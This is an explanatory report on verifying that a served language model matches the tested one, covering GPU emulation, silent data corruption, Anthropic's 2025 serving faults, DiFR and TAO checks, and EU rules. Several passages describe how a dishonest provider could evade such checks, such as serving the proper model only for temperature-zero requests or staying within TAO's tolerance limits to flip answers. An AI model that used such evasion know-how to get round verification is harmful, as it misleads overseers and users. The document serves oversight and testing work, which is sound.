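Many studies explain a behaviour with a circuit, a small set of a model's components that supposedly produces it. To measure the circuit's faithfulness, researchers ablate all the other components, which means overwriting their outputs, and see how much of the behaviour remains. They can overwrite an output with zero, its average over many prompts, or its value on another prompt.

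Suppose the correct answer leads by a margin of 10. The circuit supplies 6, and a component outside it supplies the other 4 on every prompt. If the researcher replaces that component's output with its average, the margin stays at 10 and the circuit scores 100 per cent, but replacing the output with zero lowers the margin to 6 and the score to 60 per cent. According to Ameisen and colleagues, Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that real faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices of this kind.

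Ablating every component outside the circuit at once can also hide parts that matter. If one omitted component adds 4 to the margin and another subtracts 4, removing both leaves the margin unchanged and the circuit appears complete, even though removing either one alone would change the margin by 4. A researcher can catch this by also ablating random subsets of the omitted components. In a refusal circuit, the omitted components might include one that pushes the model to comply and another that normally counteracts it.

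## Can a model's hardware be emulated exactly?

A stand-in that matched the deployed system in every bit, including its intermediate values, would produce the same outputs by the same mechanism. The easiest way to get one is to run the same software on the same type of GPU. Someone without that GPU needs an emulator, a program that reproduces the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) presents an emulator that covers several Nvidia GPUs.

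### What an emulator has to copy

A GPU does most of a language model's arithmetic in its matrix units, which add up long lists of products. Standard floating-point arithmetic would round after every addition, which needs extra circuitry. Nvidia's units instead add a block of products in one go. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, worked out the steps:

1. Multiply each pair of inputs exactly.
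2. Find the largest exponent among the products and the running total, and shift the other numbers to line up with it.
3. Cut off all digits beyond a fixed number of binary places.
4. Add what remains, and cut the result down to the 32-bit format.

The size of the block and the number of places depend on the GPU and the input format.

| Input format | GPU | Products added at once | Binary places kept |
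|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | V100 | 4 | 23 |
| 16-bit | A100, L40S | 8 | 24 |
| 16-bit | H100, B200 | 16 | 25 |
| 8-bit | L40S | 16 | 13 |
| 8-bit | H100 | 32 | 13 |
| 8-bit | B200 | 32 | 25 |

Suppose a unit adds three products, 2.25, t and t, where t is 2⁻²³. The exact sum, 2.25 + 2t, fits in a 32-bit floating-point number. But if the unit adds the products one at a time in that order, it gets 2.25. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers between 2 and 4 are 2t apart, so 2.25 + t is halfway between two of them, and standard rounding takes it to 2.25. The same happens when the second t is added. On a matrix unit, the answer also depends on which two numbers were multiplied to make 2.25.

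| Arithmetic | 2.25 made as 1.5 × 1.5 | 2.25 made as 1 × 2.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, left to right | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| V100 | 2.25 + 2t | 2.25 |
| A100 | 2.25 + 2t | 2.25 + 2t |

In binary, 1.5 × 1.5 is 10.01 with an exponent of 0. The V100 leaves it in that form, so its 23 places reach down to t and it keeps both small products. But it stores the input 2.25 as 1.001 with an exponent of 1. The 23 places then reach only to 2t, so it cuts off both small products. The A100 keeps one more place, so by the same rules it loses nothing in either case.

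Nvidia GPUs compute exponentials, reciprocals and square roots in circuits separate from the matrix units. These circuits approximate the answers from built-in tables, and Cankaya found that their results can differ from the correctly rounded answer by up to two units in the last place. The emulator reproduces these results by looking them up. For the exponential, Cankaya ran every possible 32-bit input through the GPU and saved the results in a 4-gigabyte table.

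The emulator also has to reproduce what the software does. A matrix unit computes only a short part of a long sum, and the program determines how the parts are combined. In one attention routine, the compiler merges a multiplication and an addition into a single instruction, which rounds once instead of twice. The sines and cosines that encode each token's position come from a mathematical library whose GPU version gives slightly different results from the usual CPU version.

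### Finding the rules by experiment

Nvidia documents little of this, so Khattak and Mikaitis inferred the rules by running test inputs. For example, to count the places that the L40S keeps for 8-bit inputs, they added 1 and two copies of a small power of two. Two copies of 2⁻¹³ gave 1 + 2⁻¹², but smaller powers were lost, so the unit keeps 13 places.

Designed tests can only find features someone thought to look for. Khattak and Mikaitis therefore wrote a software model of each unit and compared it with the real GPU on 10⁷ random inputs for each of several ranges of values. When the two disagreed, they studied the failures, corrected the model and repeated the comparison. On one set of 16-bit inputs, the V100 model they had built from designed tests alone was wrong 22.5 per cent of the time. Two models published by other researchers were wrong 45 and 55.4 per cent of the time. These failures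 showed that the units leave products such as 10.01 in their original form.

A mismatch reported by a user revealed a second hidden rule, which applies only to extremely small numbers. Without this rule, a model of the A100 was wrong on only 0.006 per cent of inputs in that range and on none in a neighbouring range. Random testing can therefore pass a wrong model if it misses the inputs that expose the error. The third version matched all 11 GPUs on every test. This doesn't prove that it is exact, since even 16 pairs of 8-bit inputs have about 10⁷⁷ possible combinations, but Khattak and Mikaitis argue that the units are too simple to have many more undiscovered special cases.

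Other work supports the approach. *Hawkeye* used its own tests on three generations of Nvidia GPUs and reproduced products of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices exactly on an ordinary processor. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) extends Khattak and Mikaitis's software to five GPUs from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor.

### A whole model on an ordinary processor

Cankaya combined rules of this kind with the exponential tables and the software's order of addition, and tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. For a single feed-forward layer, the emulator predicted every intermediate value correctly on four GPUs (A100, L40, L40S and H100). For an attention layer reading 4,000 tokens, it matched all 71 million values compared. Cankaya also ran a full pass through the model, from the input tokens through all 36 pairs of layers to the final scores, and found no differences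 from an A100.

The hardest part to copy was closed-source software. The emulator first followed CUTLASS, a library of matrix routines with public source code, but PyTorch normally uses Nvidia's closed library, cuBLAS. On an L40 processing 256 input tokens, the two libraries gave different results for 71 per cent of the values in one step, usually by one or two units in the last place. Cankaya could find no pattern in how cuBLAS chooses a routine for each matrix size, and so catalogued its choices and matched each routine to one of four ways of ordering the additions.

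With the catalogue, the emulator matched cuBLAS in every test on the A100 and L40S. On the H100 it failed in one case, with an input of 100 tokens. In that case, 37.9 per cent of the values in one step were wrong because cuBLAS had switched to a family of routines whose order of addition Cankaya had not worked out.

Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, have since found a way to infer such orders from a program's outputs. They set every term of a long sum to zero except a tiny number r at the start and an adjacent pair, +L and −L, further along, where L is large. If the program adds r and +L in the same partial sum, rounding wipes out r and the total is 0. If the pair is entirely within a later partial sum, it cancels there and r survives. In a sum of 576 terms, r first survived when the pair started at position 192 (counting from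 0), so the first part had 192 terms. It next vanished when the pair started at position 383 and straddled the next boundary. The library had therefore split the sum into three parts of 192 terms each.

Yang and colleagues used the recovered orders to write their own GPU routines and compared them with cuBLAS on 110,813 random matrix sizes on a recent Nvidia GPU, the GB300. The results matched bit for bit on all but 60 sizes, where a bug made cuBLAS leave out the end of the sum. They also report complete agreement on the H100, apart from the bug. Their method probably supplies what Cankaya's emulator lacked there, though an exact emulator would also have to copy the bug.

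Cankaya's emulator does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only some of the weights. Most leading models use this design. Cankaya read the code of one such model and found no arithmetic that the emulator lacks. The emulator also does not cover training. Khattak and Mikaitis did not model the 4-bit formats on Nvidia's newest GPUs.

### The conditions for identical results

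Cankaya also ran unmodified inference software on rented GPUs to find out what has to stay the same for a model to give identical results. Reproducing a run requires knowing five things.

| Condition | What Cankaya found |
|---|---|
| GPU model | Two versions of the A100 agreed in every bit, as did the H100 and H200, but the A100, L40S and H100 all differed |
| Weights, in the number format used | Changing the format had the largest effect |
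| Software versions and routines | One major update to Nvidia's software changed activations by 1 to 5 per cent, while a minor one changed nothing on the A100 |
| How the work is divided among GPUs | Giving each GPU whole layers changed nothing, but splitting individual layers can change results |
| Batch size at every step | It often changed the results, but the content of the other requests never did |

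If the service picks tokens at random, the reproduction also needs the same random choices.

Exact emulation requires more than knowing how the matrix units work. According to Khattak and Mikaitis, the matrix units of the A100 and L40S treat 16-bit inputs identically, but Cankaya found different activations when the same 16-bit model ran on both GPUs. The software may have combined the partial sums in a different order on each.

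With all five conditions fixed, Cankaya found only one source of real randomness, atomic addition. Each group of threads adds its partial sum to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of the additions depends on delays that vary from run to run. Cankaya found atomic additions only in some routines for models with integer weights. A 4-bit copy of Qwen3-8B gave varying results with one integer-weight routine and identical results with another, so switching routines can make such a model's results repeatable.

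In Cankaya's rough ranking, number format causes the largest differences, followed by the choice of attention routine, the GPU model, and then batch size and the splitting of layers. In one test, switching between two 4-bit versions of a model while also moving from an A100 to an H100 produced about 27 times as much difference as changing the GPU alone. Changing the attention routine along with the GPU produced 10.5 times as much, and changing the batch size along with the GPU produced only 1.08 times as much. The tests used different models, so these figures are only a rough guide. The ranking fits Blagojevich and Sunderland's counts of changed decisions.

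### What exactness is worth

With exact emulation, the laboratory in the opening example could learn what the served model does with each of its 1,000 requests at a given batch size, even where there are near-ties. As with batch-invariant kernels, it would learn nothing about other requests.

The result also holds for only one configuration. A customer's request might be batched with anywhere from zero to several dozen others, and each batch size may need its own run. A new GPU or library version requires working out new rules.

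Cankaya estimates the work the emulator must do but gives no measured running time. For a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token and a conversation of 6,000 tokens, a large server processor would need a little over a minute to do the arithmetic in the ordinary way. Cankaya expects emulation to take at least ten times as long, or about 12 minutes. At that speed, one processor would take nearly nine days to emulate 1,000 conversations and more than 23 years to emulate a million. Emulation is therefore practical for a sample of conversations, but not for the large test suites that safety claims about rare behaviour require.

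A laboratory with the right GPUs can run the tests on them faster than in an emulator and just as exactly. An emulator is more useful to outsiders without that hardware, including those who want to check a provider's claims. The rules behind it could also help with formal verification, because Murray's certificates and George and colleagues' TorchLean would both need a description like Khattak and Mikaitis's before they could cover a matrix unit.

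### Chips that give wrong answers

An emulator predicts what a healthy chip would compute, but some chips have defects that occasionally produce a wrong result without any error signal. Engineers call this silent data corruption.

The best figures on how often silent corruption occurs come from training. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents, traced to 13 faulty GPUs, in 35 million GPU-hours of training jobs at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have about one incident every eight days. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure. Figures from other companies are similar. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from Meta that works out at about one silent corruption every eight days on 16,000 GPUs, and one from Google of an event every one to two weeks in its clusters.

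A faulty chip usually keeps making errors, but the rate varies enormously. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the work that had exposed faults in 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance, the share of replays that went wrong ranged from 0.000001 to 100 per cent. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports that known defective AI chips produced a median of one wrong output per 1,100 hours of checking.

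Testing chips before use misses many faults. Only a quarter of the faults in Zheng and colleagues' study appeared before deployment, and 40 per cent appeared after about a year of service. Some faults also show up only with particular operations or ranges of numbers. Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's diagnostic tests on eight machines they knew were faulty, and the tests caught two. In one of the eight, a single matrix unit gave wrong answers, while other circuits in the same part of the chip handled the same inputs correctly. An emulator that copies the matrix unit's design perfectly would still mispredict that GPU's output.

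The margin rule gives less protection against these faults than against rounding, because the errors can be huge. On one of Lei and colleagues' GPUs, a result that should have been −8.58 × 10²⁰ sometimes came out close to zero, with the wrong sign, or as infinity. Other errors are easy to miss, such as those smaller than 0.001 on one of Zheng and colleagues' GPUs. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated defects in the circuits of an Nvidia GPU. Only 1.01 per cent of the silent errors produced infinity or an invalid number, the two signs that software can most easily check for.

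Many faults have no effect on a model's answer. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) reports that one injected fault disturbed a language model's run 21.7 per cent of the time and eight faults did so 85.6 per cent of the time. Those figures include crashes, so they do not show how often a fault would turn a refusal into compliance. Since faulty chips are rare, they should have little effect on a model's overall failure rate.

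A fault during training has a different effect, because it can change the model's weights. *TrainSDC* (2026) found that some of these errors fade as training continues while others do lasting damage, and that the faults with the largest immediate effect are not always the most harmful. But tests of the finished model use the same damaged weights that customers get, so such a fault does not make the tested model differ from the one customers use.

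Exact reproduction makes faults easier to detect. If healthy GPUs always give the same bits under the same conditions, a single differing bit points to a fault or an unrecorded change in the set-up. Without that guarantee, a small error looks like ordinary rounding. Lei and colleagues' monitoring system repeats suspicious calculations and compares the results bit by bit, and it slowed training by only 0.86 per cent. An operator serving a model could do the same by rerunning a sample of requests on a second GPU. But a matching result would not prove the first GPU healthy. When Lei and colleagues repeated a small training run 50 times on a GPU they knew to be faulty, only one run went wrong.

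## How can one show that the tested model is the one being served?

McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) is Anthropic's account of three faults in its serving systems that made its Claude models give worse answers between August and early September 2025. Nobody had meant to change the models. The company ran Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aimed for equivalent quality on all of them.

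### Three faults that the tests missed

From 5 August, one fault sent about 0.8 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could read a million tokens at once. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16 per cent two days later. About 30 per cent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than the average suggests.

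On 25 August, a configuration error on the TPU servers began giving high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors.

The last fault involved a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. Claude computed its token probabilities in BF16, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. The operations then gave different results for which token was most probable, and the software sometimes dropped that token from the candidates. Anthropic had added a workaround for a rare form of this problem in December 2024. Its engineers removed the workaround in late August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug in a fast routine for finding the most probable tokens. The routine returned completely wrong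 results at certain batch sizes. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before and after the routine, and on whether debugging tools were switched on.

A wide margin does not protect against a fault like this. If a refusal begins with a token that has a probability of 99 per cent and the software drops that token, the answer must start with a token from the remaining 1 per cent, which may include the start of a compliant answer. Users reported poor answers rather than unsafe ones, but the bug could also have affected responses to harmful requests.

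Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not detect the decline. McAllister explains that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token may not change a test score. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations, and each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. On 9 September, Anthropic's public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), still described the misrouting as affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The company has since begun running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

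In spring 2026, Claude Code's answers got worse again, but this time the model and its serving software were unaffected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model: a lower default amount of reasoning, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from a conversation, and a new instruction to keep answers short. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, but when Anthropic later removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3 per cent drop. Checking the weights and arithmetic would not have detected any of the three changes.

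### Comparing replies with a trusted copy

To show that the tested model is the one being served, the tester has to record the configuration used in the safety tests, and someone then has to check that the replies users receive come from that configuration.

The strictest check is to rerun a request on matching hardware or an emulator and require bit-for-bit identical output. But an honest provider that serves the same weights on two types of GPU would fail this check. Cryptography can prove that a provider ran the right computation without anyone rerunning it, but producing the proof is very slow. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a system that takes about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights.

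Their own method accepts that honest replies vary a little and measures whether a provider's replies vary more than they should. It relies on how software picks tokens at random. Many inference engines add a random number to each token's score and choose the token with the highest total:

total = score + T × noise,

where T is the temperature. A starting number called the seed determines all the noise, so a verifier who knows the seed can reproduce it exactly. The verifier runs a trusted copy of the model on the prompt and the provider's reply, adds the same noise and sees which token should have won at each position. Suppose that T is 1 and the trusted copy gives these totals:

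| Token | Score | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 4.20 | 1.11 | 5.31 |
| "Sorry" | 5.00 | 0.30 | 5.30 |
| "Sure" | 3.00 | 0.40 | 3.40 |

The verifier expects "I". If the provider returned "Sorry", the divergence is only 0.01, which rounding could easily explain, but "Sure" would give 1.91, which is much harder to explain by rounding. The verifier caps extreme values and averages the divergence over many tokens. It always gives the trusted copy the provider's text up to the token being compared, so an early difference in wording does not carry over into later comparisons. Processing a finished reply is also several times faster than generating one.

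Karvonen and colleagues tested this method, Token-DiFR, on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights. More than 98 per cent of an honest provider's tokens matched the verifier's exactly. With 300 tokens, about the length of one long reply, the method detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection), counting only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1 per cent of honest batches. Storing the model's cache of earlier results in 8 bits was a subtler change that usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Small changes take this many tokens to detect because even a misconfigured provider often returns the expected token more than 95 per cent of the time.

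Randomly sampling real traffic would be a reasonable way to look for faults like Anthropic's. When 0.8 per cent of requests were going to the wrong servers, a checker would have needed 373 random requests for a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one misrouted request. At the peak of 16 per cent, the checker would have needed only 18. The sample would have needed to cover many users, since one user's messages tended to stay on the same server. Each reply would also need its own score, because an average over thousands of good replies could hide a few bad ones.

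Someone still has to decide how much variation counts as honest. With the 30-billion-weight model, one widely used library produced differences about as large as those from an 8-bit cache, though it ran the same weights at the same precision. Karvonen and colleagues left that library out of their main baseline and leave it to the user to decide whether to accept such differences. When the baseline included several types of GPU, the basic version of the method could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 on this model, but it could when the verifier and provider used the same set-up.

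A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares activations instead of tokens. The provider multiplies its activations a by a random matrix P, which reduces thousands of numbers to as few as two, and sends the result as a fingerprint. The verifier does the same with its own activations â and measures the distance ‖Pa − Pâ‖. Activations differ slightly even when the chosen token is the same, so two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization. But the fingerprint shows only that the right model processed the text, not that it chose the words, so this method would miss a fault in the token-picking software like the one caused by Anthropic's compiler bug.

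### When the checker has no weights

Both versions of DiFR require the model's weights. A company can use DiFR to monitor its own servers, and anyone can use it to check services that host open models. Karvonen and colleagues report that some hosts of Kimi K2 matched the developer's own version only 61 to 72 per cent of the time on a rough measure of how it used tools, which suggests some need for such checks. If a host does not let users set the seed, users can send requests at temperature zero, which removes the sampling noise. But a dishonest host could serve the proper model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

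Users of a closed model have much less information, but *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, shows that they can identify one number format. Services that report log probabilities calculate them by shifting every token's score by the same amount. The method searches for a shift that turns the reported values back into numbers that a given format can represent. Twenty values from one request were enough to show that GPT-4 produced its scores in 32 bits and GPT-4o in BF16. However, the format of the final scores does not establish the format of the weights, because a model with 4-bit weights can still produce 16-bit scores.

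### Setting a limit for each operation

*TAO* applies a tolerance to each operation in the network rather than to the final reply. The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its result, a short code that it cannot later match to a different result. Anyone with the weights may rerun the request and dispute the answer. In a dispute, the provider splits the computation into parts, and the challenger picks the first part whose output is too far from their own. They then split that part in the same way, and continue until they reach a single operation. With 1,000 operations and ten parts per round, this takes three rounds.

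The limit for that operation can be proved or measured. For a sum of n numbers, the proved limit grows roughly in proportion to n, as in Murray's certificates. If rounding errors behave randomly, a limit that holds with a probability of at least 99.93 per cent grows only with √n, and for 4,096 numbers it is about 16 times tighter. For measured limits, *TAO* runs 50 sample inputs on several types of GPU, records how far the results differ, and triples the differences as a safety margin.

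The researchers then tried to cheat by changing the result of every operation by as much as the limits allowed, to make the model give a chosen wrong answer. The table shows how often they succeeded when that answer was already one of the model's highest-scoring alternatives.

| Type of limit | BERT-large (text) | ResNet-152 (images) | Qwen3-8B (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved for the worst case | 58.6% | 0% | 12.6% |
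| Proved to hold with high probability | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Measured | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the worst-case limit ensures that an honest provider is never falsely accused, as long as its hardware follows the standard rounding rules. But a dishonest provider can stay within that limit and still change more than half of the BERT answers in this group, because small permitted errors in many operations can add up to more than the margin of the final decision. The measured limits stopped all 1,250 attacks on each model and raised no disputes in 1,000 honest runs, but they depend on the GPUs and inputs used to set them, and a better attack might get through. The tests ran in 32-bit arithmetic, so a service running in 16 bits or fewer would need new limits.

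| Check | What the checker needs | Does an honest change of GPU pass? | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical bits | Weights and every run condition, including batch sizes | Usually not | Nothing, in the replies checked |
| Token-DiFR | Weights, replies and seeds | Usually | Changes no larger than honest variation |
| Activation-DiFR | Weights and fingerprints | Usually | Faults in how the software picks tokens |
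| *TAO*, measured limits | Weights, and intermediate results in a dispute | Yes, if the limits cover that GPU | Changes within the limits |

When a company monitors its own service on hardware it controls, requiring bit-identical results is worth the effort, because any difference then needs an explanation. Outsiders will usually have to accept results that match within a tolerance. That is enough to detect an undeclared 4-bit copy, but not to show whether the served model will refuse a request that the tested model only narrowly refused.

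### What developers disclose

Anthropic's September 2026 system card relies on final snapshots by default, but outside assessors may also see earlier versions. OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints of GPT-5 Thinking as well as the final launch candidates, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Assessors needed OpenAI's permission to publish pre-release results, and could publish without it only if they ran their tests independently on the deployed model.

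If a developer states that its tests used the final snapshot, readers know which weights it tested but not which number format, engine, batch size or product settings it used. All of the faults at Anthropic involved factors like these.

Hosts sometimes disclose more about the arithmetic. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer*, about serving the open models Kimi and GLM, states that an 8-bit cache allows more simultaneous requests than a 16-bit one and costs about 30 per cent less per token. It calls the two "indistinguishable", and their published scores differ by a point or less on the public benchmarks listed. But those benchmarks cover mathematics, science and general knowledge, and Kadadekar's audit of quantized models found that such scores can stay steady while refusals fall sharply.

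### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

Providers of the most advanced models can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) recognises that one model may have many versions, and gives examples with different fine-tuning, tools or safety measures. It doesn't list a change of number format as an example, but its definition is broad enough to cover a quantized copy that many people use.

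The Code requires evaluations to have "external validity", meaning that their results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test, but it does not require a provider to test the exact configuration it serves. A provider may show external validity by documenting the test environment and how it differs from the real one. The provider must also describe the versions on the market and how their risks differ, and test the model with tools and surrounding software that match those it expects people to use. If it deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines its case for safety, it must reassess the risks before releasing the change. An accidental fault like the compiler bug would require an updated report only after the provider had reason to believe that the fault undermined that case.

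One provision could let a provider skip outside evaluation of an unsafe copy. It exempts any version that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The version must raise no materially different risk scenario, score at most negligibly higher on relevant quick benchmarks, and have no known difference that could foreseeably increase the risk. The benchmark condition makes sense for dangerous abilities, since a less capable model is usually less dangerous, but a quantized copy will often score the same or slightly lower even if it refuses far less. The last condition should exclude such a copy. A provider could hardly call the loss of refusals unforeseeable after the audits of quantized models, but it may not know about the loss if it has never measured the copy's refusals.

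### The missing step in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for aircraft and nuclear plants. Samwald and colleagues require similar reports, in which a provider must justify why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. METR, which evaluates AI models, has published an example safety framework with separate headings for "Safely derived models" and "Reassessment for material changes".

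If the evidence comes from a different version, the inference from that version to the served one needs its own evidence. For the laboratory whose model refused all 1,000 harmful requests, a disagreement of 0.1 per cent between the two versions put the upper limit on the served model's failure rate at about 0.4 per cent. If 0.8 per cent of requests also reach untested, misconfigured servers, all of those requests could fail, so the limit rises to about 1.2 per cent. If 16 per cent were misrouted, the limit would exceed 16 per cent, and the original test would hardly affect it. The true rate would probably be far lower, but the laboratory would have no evidence of that.

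### What a test report should record

To let a reader judge the gap between the tested and served systems, a report needs to give:

- the exact snapshot of the weights, ideally with a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if any weight does), and any training done since the test;
- the number formats of the weights, activations and cache, both in the test and in service;
- the inference engine, software versions, type of chip, division of work among chips and range of batch sizes;
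- the system prompt, chat template, temperature, length limit, reasoning setting and any filters outside the model;
- how many decisions changed when the tester repeated the same run, and how many changed between the tested and served versions on the same prompts, with refusals counted separately;
- the replies, seeds and token probabilities, so that someone can later compare the served model with the tested one;
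- how often the provider checks live traffic, and which changes would make it repeat the safety tests.
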